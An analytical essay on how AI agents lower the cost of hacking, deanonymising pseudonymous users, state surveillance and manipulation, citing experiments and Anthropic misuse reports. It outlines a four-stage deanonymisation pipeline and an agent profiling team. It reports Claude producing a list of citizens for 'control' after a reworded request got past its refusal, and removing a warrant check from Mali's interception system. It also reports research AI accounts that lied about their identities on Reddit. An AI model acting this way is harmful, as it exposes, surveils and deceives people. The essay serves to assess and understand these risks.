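Checking is also easier to automate for some tasks than for others. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues had a model look for security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers had to check each one by hand to find the 19 that were real. By 2026 a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had agents write attack code, test it on copies of the target product and revise it until it worked. An agent can test whether its code gets into a machine, but it has no comparable test for whether an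 anonymous account belongs to a particular teacher, or whether a rumour will persuade her neighbours.

### Less valuable targets

Carlini and colleagues explain that most people have been fairly safe from elaborate attacks because carrying them out on many victims would have taken too much human work. An attacker could either spend weeks on one bank or send the same crude message to millions of people. They express an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers had little reason to target it.

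Language models could let attackers target many people in depth. In the worked example, the cost of one more target falls from $150 to about $11. A blackmailer with 100 possible victims worth $200 each and 1,000 worth $20 each could profitably pursue only the first 100 at $150 per target, but all 1,100 at $11.

Anthropic similarly concluded in September 2026 that autonomy lowers the skill and labour an attack requires but leaves the possible payoffs "largely unchanged", which makes marginal targets worth attacking and encourages operations with more victims and less attention to each. One Russian-speaking criminal found a method that worked on an AI company, adapted it slightly and used it against about thirty others in four days. However, Anthropic was writing about cyberattacks, and its conclusion may not apply to surveillance or propaganda, where the payoff is rarely money.

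Operators may also not adopt cheaper methods. Musser notes that propaganda offices may settle for good-enough results, and that a department whose standing depends on its headcount has a reason to avoid saving labour. Deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) remained a minor part of Russian operations for years, although some analysts in the 2010s had expected a wave of them. Musser suspects that ease of use matters more to such offices than capability. If so, agents that take instructions in plain words should spread faster than deepfakes did.

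Surveillance is a more worrying precedent. In a survey that Bankston and Soltani cite, 83% of more than seventy law enforcement agencies used GPS to track suspects. Police don't need to profit from each person they follow, and a cheap method lets them follow people on weaker suspicion.

### More attempts and more harm

Even if operators do more, the harm may not grow in proportion. Agents also reduce the cost of defence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that language models help software makers read code, confirm flaws and draft repairs. It adds that a working attack costs more than the model time spent on it, since many of the flaws a model suggests are useless to an attacker.

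The objection that defenders can use agents too is a good one for software, because a company can run agents on its own code before an attacker does. It is weaker for surveillance and manipulation, where the defender is often one person with no security staff. If someone's old forum posts reveal where she works, she can delete the posts but not the copies that others have kept.

Harm can increase greatly even when the payoffs don't change. The blackmailer in the example earns less than $9,000 extra from the 1,000 additional victims, but eleven times as many people are now being blackmailed, and each may suffer far more than $20 worth of harm. The operator's small profit per victim is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

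The objection is stronger for influence operations. A thousand articles that nobody reads do little more harm than ten, and the operations in Anthropic's cases typically drew little engagement. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how bad the worst cases are. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes, a person directed every step.

### What stays expensive

Agents do little to reduce several costs that the formula leaves out, including the cost of fake accounts. Musser warns that running a large network of them often costs more than writing the posts. The criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies automated the opening of accounts, but still paid fees to commercial services, rather than wages to workers, to get past the sign-up checks.

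Private data can still be hard to obtain. Agents can read public posts almost for free, but the Enron experiment simulates an attacker who already controls the victim's computer. The French-speaking hacktivist had to break into a campaign management platform to get about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. States can often demand such data, and companies can buy some of it, so the difficulty varies widely between operators.

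An audience is hard to build with AI models alone. The pro-Russian scripts broadcast in the Central African Republic had listeners because they aired on a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded and funded in 2017. Claude could write a script in moments, but it could not supply a radio frequency or listeners' years of familiarity with the station. Across Anthropic's influence cases, the material with the widest genuine reach was distributed by state media.

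Operators also have to avoid being caught, and each additional victim is another person who might complain or investigate. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Cheaper labour does not reduce the prison sentence that operators risk, though a government's own agents seldom risk prison at home.

Losing access to a model is a much smaller penalty. Musser assumed that a propagandist whose account is closed needs half an hour to two hours to resume. If the only alternative were writing by hand, a provider would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to make the model not worth using. If an open-weight model were nearly as good, the propagandist would switch to it much sooner. Monitoring could then add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

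## Identifying, profiling and watching people

Much of what people think of as private is already public. Someone who writes about her divorce under a pseudonym may have mentioned her town in 2019, her job in 2021 and her old school last month, each in a different discussion. Anyone could read all three posts, but hardly anyone would take the trouble to find and combine them. This protection is called practical obscurity. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have largely ended it for people who write under pseudonyms. The models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, and the main difference is that the search now takes much less effort.

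Practical obscurity matters because of aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately identify a person once somebody combines them. Suppose a pseudonymous writer in a city of 600,000 people mentions being a nurse, keeping bees and growing up in Portugal, and assume these traits are unrelated. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, there are 6,000 nurses. If one in 200 keeps bees, about 30 of those nurses do. If one in 300 grew up in Portugal, the expected number of people with all three traits is only 0.1, so anyone found there with all three is almost certainly the writer. Lermen and colleagues cite a similar result from real data, Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

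Computers could already match anonymous records to named people when the data was in neat tables. In the 2000s, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named reviews on a public website. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of this with agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave each agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few slightly altered ratings from one of them, and asked which history the ratings came from. With two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time and one using Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. With eight ratings, all of them scored at least 97%. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only plain instructions, while the original method relied on rules that experts had designed for this kind of data.

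Agents can also identify people from data that isn't in a table. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories released by the internet company AOL in 2006 and had it look for their owners on the web. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This linked their names to every search in their histories, including any about illness, debt or family crises. In one case the clues were a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few particular venues, none of which identified the person alone. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is not a typical success rate.

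An operator might want to identify one person, profile many people or watch a whole population. A police officer who wants to know who runs a satirical account needs one correct name. A ministry that wants to rank a province's critics by influence needs thousands of profiles, but can often tolerate mistakes in some. Watching a population requires a steady supply of data, such as phone records, which is usually harder to get than to analyse. Experiments have mostly tested identification and profiling, while most documented operations involve profiling and watching.

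### Putting a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues tested three tasks: identifying the real person behind an anonymous account, finding a known person's secret account (as a stalker might), and linking two pseudonymous accounts that belong to the same person.

In the task of naming an account's owner, the targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed names, account handles and personal links. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86. This leaves one user unaccounted for, which hardly affects the result. Precision, the share of named matches that are right, was 90% (226 of 251). Recall, the share of all targets correctly matched, was 67% (226 of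 338). At $1 to $4 per attempt, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

The agent did this without a team. It did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. Among 25 users of academic forums, it named 13 correctly and five incorrectly. Among 36 people discussing software careers, it named nine correctly and one incorrectly. It probably named so few because many of them wrote about programming in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

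For the other two tasks, Lermen and colleagues used a fixed sequence of four stages:

1. Extract. A model reads a person's posts and lists traits that could help to identify them.
2. Search. Software converts each list into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar lists get similar numbers. It then retrieves the closest candidates.
3. Reason. A stronger model compares the candidates on this shortlist and picks the best one, or none.
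4. Calibrate. A model scores or ranks the proposed matches, so that the operator can discard the doubtful ones.

This order keeps costs down because the expensive model reads only a few candidates for each target. The researchers compared their method with an adaptation of the Netflix method, which represents each person as a table of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Task | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of the Netflix method |
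| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match users across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later posts, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

The Netflix method was a weak baseline here because its designers built it for ratings, not conversation. Comparing the stages is more useful. On the LinkedIn task, embeddings alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

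The figure for film forums is low partly because the model saw only reviews, and half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. This is another example of aggregation, as each additional film makes the user easier to find.

A real operator would often face far more candidates. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted this formula to the decline, where N is the number of candidates:

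Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Recall in the LinkedIn test therefore falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in candidates, and would be about 45% with a million candidates. A similar projection for the earlier and later Reddit posts gives about 35%. The LinkedIn projection is safer because a million candidates is about 11 times the largest pool the researchers tested for LinkedIn, but 100 times the largest for Reddit.

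### How many people get the wrong name

At the rates in the Hacker News test, an operator who tried to identify the people behind 10,000 accounts would get about 6,690 correct names and 740 wrong ones. Each wrong name could lead to someone being blamed for what another person wrote.

The proportion of wrong names would probably be higher for accounts whose owners were trying to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would fall, but argue that the agent should not make wrong guesses more often. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the agent still misnamed 7.4% of accounts but correctly named only 5%, the operator's 10,000 accounts would yield 500 correct names and 740 wrong ones, so about six in ten names on the list would be wrong.

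Accounts whose owners are not among the candidates at all make the problem worse. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match among the candidates. Of those accounts, T is the share that the system matches correctly and M is the share it matches incorrectly. Of the accounts with no true match, F is the share that the system matches to someone anyway. When π is small, nearly all accounts have no true match, so even a small F can produce more wrong names than right ones.

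Lermen and colleagues report that their method could still find 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require a false-positive rate (F) of about one in a million, but they measured F on only 5,000 accounts, which is too few to support their figure. Finding no errors among that many accounts is compatible with a true rate of up to about six in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

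Operators can easily reduce errors by keeping only the matches that the model rates with high confidence. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 15 combinations of models and settings. For the six best, dropping matches rated below high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the same confidence label isn't equally reliable across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high-confidence matches were right only 44% of the time, compared with 97% for matches it rated very high.

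Some operators won't bother to filter their lists. A security service that wants to frighten critics can question everyone on its list, and it may also frighten the people it questions by mistake.

### People who leave fewer traces

All these tests have a selection problem. Researchers can only tell whether an agent is right about people whose identities they can check, and those people have usually left public traces. Most of the Hacker News users in the experiment had probably never tried to be anonymous, since they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles.

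Wen and Li found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. They then had a model write an invented interview with each person, including details from the person's public web pages but no names. The five best combinations of model and settings each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

They also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. Only 43 interviews (3.4%) gave a match that passed the researchers' checks. The researchers had no list of the true identities, so they generally accepted a match if the model named the same person in at least three of four runs. A mistake the model made consistently would also pass.

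The difference between 48% and 3.4% reflects differences in the tests as well as in the people. The tests on the real interviews mainly used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model not used in the main test, and the checks were stricter. Still, a drop that large suggests that the tests with known identities are a poor guide to how many ordinary people an agent could find.

Occupation makes a big difference. On average, the models identified 51% of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are in public indexes, and few other people share the combination, whereas an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. A dissident who never discusses her work, town or family is probably still quite safe from this method, but it may identify a dissident historian who complains online about the archive she uses.

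What the models had learned in training also contributed to the results. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. People with little public material about them would be harder to identify this way. Removing public pages now would not remove what a downloaded model has already learned from them.

The objection about traces is therefore a good reason not to apply the headline figures to the whole population, but it doesn't make the danger small. Many of the people whom governments want to identify, such as journalists, academics and campaigners, have public careers. Others wrote their most revealing posts years ago, when only a determined investigator would have connected them. The models are also improving quickly. On a sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%.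 The sample included only interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, so both figures are too high for people in general, but the gap between the models is large.

### A team of agents that writes profiles

A profile can be useful to an operator even without a name. If an account's owner is lonely, in debt and quarrelling with her employer, she is a promising target for a fraudster or a recruiter, who can message her through the account.

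*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a team of agents built to write such profiles. Its four roles are based on how police profile unknown offenders. The Strategist decides what to do next. The Retriever collects ten of the user's posts at a time. The Extractor lists the personal details it can infer, each with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer adds these details to the profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left. The team has a lead agent, but its members take turns instead of searching in parallel.

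Many of the clues are indirect. The team inferred something about one Reddit user's height from his worry, while choosing a car, about fitting comfortably into a Mazda Miata, a very small sports car. The team found an average of 86 details per person across 250 active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments. Fewer than 5% of the users had given an explicit identifier. More than half of the details concerned sensitive matters such as health or relationships.

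Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these details and judged every one with a score of 4 or 5 to be correct. But they didn't know who the users were, so they had no independent record to check against. If a user had lied about being a doctor, the team could have put the lie in the profile and the two researchers could have approved it.

Putting a name to a profile was harder. Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched the ten most identifying profiles. They narrowed each user down to fewer than five candidates, but only one user to a single person, using location, occupation, education and gender. That is a modest result for the ten easiest cases, though the agent team had no web search and did not attempt this step.

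The researchers also tested how much the team of agents improved on a single agent. They took posts from well-known people with verified Twitter accounts, masked the names and places, had AutoProfiler write profiles from the posts, and asked GPT-4 to guess who each person was.

| System, using GPT-4 | People identified | Cost per person | Cost per correct identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
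| Extractor alone | 72% | $0.23 | $0.32 |
| All four agents | 92% | $0.59 | $0.64 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The team identified more people than the single agent, but each correct identification cost twice as much on average, and each additional one cost about $1.80. A fraudster who needs a hundred victims, no matter who they are, would do better with the single agent, while a police force that wants to identify everyone on a list might pay for the team. Using a team helped weaker models more. With the open-weight model Llama-3, the share of people identified rose from 60% to 86%.

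The division into roles may not have caused the improvement. The full team read more than twice as many tokens as the Extractor alone, and Du and colleagues did not test one agent working alone with the same token budget. The test also depended on GPT-4 knowing about famous people. It shows that the profiles contained enough clues to point to a celebrity, which is much easier than naming a stranger.

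Du and colleagues estimate that the agent team worked 120 times as fast as a human profiler, who would need about an hour per person, and at a fiftieth of the cost. The estimate does not include having people check the profiles.

They also found that users who revealed sensitive matters tended to reveal less about who they were, but this pattern may come partly from the scoring. The researchers gave each type of detail one score for sensitivity and another for how identifying it was, then averaged each user's scores. Someone who writes at length about an illness therefore gets a low average for identifiability, even if they have also named their town, job and school.

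### Operations that used Claude

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found state-linked groups, contractors and a commercial vendor using Claude for surveillance, according to its September 2026 report. In some cases, Claude read material about people and wrote about them. In others, it mainly wrote surveillance software that could then run without it.

| Operation | What Claude analysed | What Claude helped to build |
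| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese religious-affairs desk | Sources in several languages, for dossiers and daily digests | No separate software reported |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" units | Material on petitioners, activists and dissidents | Automated collection and reporting |
| Two Iranian security units | 155,216 tweets | An interface for case files, and tools that collect identities |
| Iran-linked profiling of Israelis and the Jewish diaspora | Public information on hundreds of people | The automated profiling system |
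| S2T platform | Batches of social media posts | A commercial surveillance platform |
| Mali's Lakana 360 | No surveillance data reported | Most of a national interception system |

Anthropic doesn't describe any of these operations as a team of cooperating agents. It does describe one elsewhere in the same report, where a weapons group in Yemen had one instance of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. Some of the surveillance operations may also have used several agents without Anthropic mentioning it. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI is useful for surveillance, but weak evidence that teams of agents are.

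The Chinese religious-affairs desk comes closest to one person replacing an office. An operator used a group of accounts to have Claude translate and summarise material for four streams of work at once. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude filled in templates with fields for each person's activities related to China, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

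Anthropic writes in its summary of trends that this work once occupied many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account of the case doesn't include that figure or the earlier number of analysts. The case shows convincingly that one operator could run such a desk, but not how much labour the desk saved or whether its dossiers were accurate.

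"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic links three users to this work, with different degrees of automation:

- A police academy student had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive talks or monitoring their movements. Claude refused an initial request to produce a report, but complied when the student reworded it.
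- A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It also asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual explaining how to use AI for this work.
- A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect posts through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

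The cyber police had the most advanced system, which is also the clearest example of an agent used as part of continuous surveillance. The student's method was the simplest, since producing a list of ten names takes very little automation, but it may have put people in more immediate danger.

A contractor that probably served Chinese government clients ran a similar system, which processed between 15 and just over 30 foreign news articles a day, few enough for one clerk to read. Here the main benefit was that Claude turned them into a daily briefing, in the required format and political vocabulary, with little human work.

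The two Iranian units used Claude differently. One belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country. The unit had Claude analyse the network of accounts behind the 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build a web interface for a case-file system called Arman, whose files record a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but Anthropic does not say how many of those profiles involved Claude.

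The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. The unit built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks. It also built a tool that linked phone numbers to names. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of the tools. Code that looks up a phone number is much the same whoever uses it, so its purpose is hard to tell from the request alone.

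A separate operator linked to Iran profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Its automated system, which relied on Claude, added public information about each person on an existing list of targets. This is the case most like AutoProfiler, because the system worked through the list one person at a time. Anthropic does not report how accurate the profiles were or what the operator did with them. In a Chinese operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, by contrast, profiling led directly to attempts to recruit informants.

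The operator linked to S2T was building a product for clients. It had Claude classify posts by social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and its platform sorted those users into six groups, such as clerical, military and youth. Claude also helped write Arabic briefings in the style of a government report, which broke down public sentiment by nationality and suggested counterarguments. Anthropic closed the account while the platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of S2T's advertised service, such as breaking into phones, on real targets.

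Mali's Lakana 360 is by far the largest system in the report. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build it for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, flags those who use encryption, and tries to infer when people are meeting in secret. A language model on the service's own computers can write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from that part of the system. Claude did not analyse the intercepted data, and the platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

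Experiments on anonymous accounts have little bearing on a system like this. The Malian state can match a phone user against its national biometric register, so it doesn't need to guess who someone is from clues about films or jobs. AI reduced the engineering work, but the state got the data through its power over the phone companies.

### What states could already do

Governments kept files on dissidents long before language models, so these cases may show little more than governments using new software for the surveillance they already did. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. In nearly all of Anthropic's cases, the targets belonged to communities that the same governments had pursued for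 years.

But a government may now investigate more members of each community, because less expensive analysis makes less valuable targets worth pursuing. The religious-affairs desk compiled profiles of private citizens as well as cardinals, including one of an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The ten people named for "control" were also private citizens. Both cases fit that argument, but they can't show that governments now watch more people than before. Chinese police were summoning petitioners well before they had AI, and Anthropic has no earlier counts for comparison.

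Mali offers stronger evidence of a change, because a project of this size would normally need a team of engineers. Even without AI, though, Mali might have been able to buy a surveillance system from a company such as S2T. AI may have saved it the price of such a system and dependence on a foreign supplier, who might have refused or withdrawn support. Those savings have serious consequences in a country where the security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, according to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch.

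Private operators, such as an abusive former husband or a company looking for a whistleblower, may be able to do in minutes, for a few dollars, a search that would have required a private detective. Yet the surveillance section of Anthropic's report contains only operators linked to states and companies that sell surveillance. Private misuse may be rare, or it may be harder to notice because a man looking for one woman's account may need to ask only once, while a state office that produces daily reports leaves a long record of similar requests.

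## Manipulating chosen people and institutions

People worry that agent teams can handle every step of changing what a person thinks or does: learning about the target, tailoring a message to them, holding the conversation, and recording what worked to improve the next attempt. Agents are already good at learning about targets, at least those who leave public traces. The evidence on the other steps is mixed, and most of it comes from volunteers talking to a single chatbot.

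### Four kinds of influence

Manipulation is influence that works mainly because the target doesn't understand how or why someone is influencing them. It often exploits an emotional weakness or a bias in judgment. Persuasion, by contrast, offers people reasons they can examine and reject, deception makes them believe something false, and coercion threatens them with harm if they refuse. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation on 233 people making financial and emotional decisions.

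The hard case is a true message chosen to exploit a known weakness. Suppose the quarry firm's agents learn that a councillor's sister died in a road accident. The firm writes to him under its own name, with accident figures for the road that lorries would use if the council chose a rival site. Nothing in the letter is false, and councillors ought to consider road safety. But the firm sent the other councillors noise figures, and it chose accident figures for him because it expected his grief to make him give them too much weight.

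Whether this letter counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its use of deception, so the letter would be persuasion. It would count as manipulation under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the target is fully aware.

A reasonable test is whether the letter would still work if the firm told the councillor why it had picked those figures. The test has to allow for some loss of effect, because ordinary persuasion also weakens when people know the intent behind it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told people before a chat that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and showed them its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by at least 2 percentage points on each of the 60 political issues. The letter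 would probably lose nearly all its effect, so it counts as manipulation.

### Fitting the message to the target

Tailoring messages to individuals seems to add surprisingly little to their persuasiveness. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. The conversations moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. According to Simon, filling replies with facts made them more persuasive, while adapting them to a person's attitudes and demographic group did little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither tailored messages nor conversation was much more persuasive than one generic message. The British study, however, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

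The best-known test outside a survey took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to posts without disclosing that the accounts were AI. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a process much like an agent team's. For the tailored replies, one model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Models then drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

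Tailored replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%, compared with 2.7% for human replies. The 1.2-point gap between tailored and generic replies is well within the margin of error, which is roughly 8 points either way if the groups were about equal in size. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from tailoring, and the small benefit it found could be due to chance.

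The large advantage over humans is also hard to interpret. The researchers dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts. The human average also includes hurried replies, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others.

The AI accounts also lied about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of argument and deception, and its results don't show how well the same replies would have done without the false life stories.

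The forum's moderators and users objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, invented identities and profiled users. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team withdrew its paper. The objections are sound, and they explain why evidence of this kind is scarce, since an ethical experiment needs its targets' consent and so can't be run on unwilling people.

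These studies don't show that tailoring is useless. Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier trial in which a model with personal information changed opinions more than human opponents did, and lost much of that advantage without the information. The studies also used profiles with little detail. A writer learns much less from knowing that someone is a 40-year-old conservative in Ohio than from knowing that he is two months behind on his mortgage. None of the experiments tested messages based on the detailed files that agents can now compile, and it is hard to see how one could do so ethically.

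### Holding the conversation

Models are now better than expert humans at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants discussed a British policy proposal with a person or a model, typically for about 14 minutes, and the researchers measured how much their agreement with the proposal changed on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

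| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the 2024 US election, about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that was about four times the average effect of advertisements in earlier elections.

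The AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

An agent that poses as a person has to give up most of what made it better than a human debater, because a supposed retired engineer who instantly sends 300 words full of statistics will look odd. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports another disadvantage. All participants talked to a model, but those who thought it was a person argued back more and changed their minds less. A disguised agent is therefore probably about as persuasive as a very good human persuader. That is still a serious capability,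 because such people are rare and, unlike an agent, would not spend a week on one councillor for a few dollars.

Lying doesn't seem to make an agent less convincing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with models that were allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people whose model promoted the theory trusted AI more afterwards than people whose model debunked it. Later corrections reversed the effect, but a real operator wouldn't provide any. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt it had made things up.

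An operator usually wants someone to act, and changing that person's opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. However, the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the argument a councillor finds most convincing may not be the one that gets his vote.

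The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to change a country's politics, but much less of one for an operator who needs a single vote within days.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

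Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

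The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their result is good evidence against the idea that a popular assistant could slowly shift its users' politics by slipping in arguments, but weaker evidence about an agent posing as an acquaintance. Such an agent can raise the topic itself, ask for an answer and return to it the next day, whereas the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up.

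Covert influence can also work well on smaller decisions. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with the help of either a search engine or an AI agent, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. When the agent tried to persuade them, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. These people had asked for advice and probably had no strong view. An official choosing between two similar suppliers may be more like them than like a voter with firm opinions on tax.

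### Recording what worked

In principle, a team of agents could compare thousands of conversations and improve with each one. In a rough test of this idea, the Zurich experiment included replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Those replies succeeded only 9% of the time, about half the rate of the generic replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tried coaching 43 human debaters by showing them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said instead. The debaters' results improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

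Training can make models more persuasive when their effect on people's opinions is measured well. In the study with 42,000 participants, training models specifically for persuasion increased their effect more than making them larger did. But those participants reported their opinions before and after every conversation, and a covert operator doesn't get such reports from its targets.

The number of targets also limits what an operator can learn about which messages work. By a standard calculation, an operator would need about 16,000 conversations with each type of message to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between the tailored and generic replies in Zurich. The quarry firm is targeting only eleven councillors, so it can learn that one of them stopped answering, but not which style of letter works best on councillors. A fraudster with 50,000 victims could learn much more,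 because each victim either pays or doesn't.

### The cost of a changed mind

Political campaigns provide the clearest estimate of cost. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, according to Simon. That saving of a quarter to a half is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

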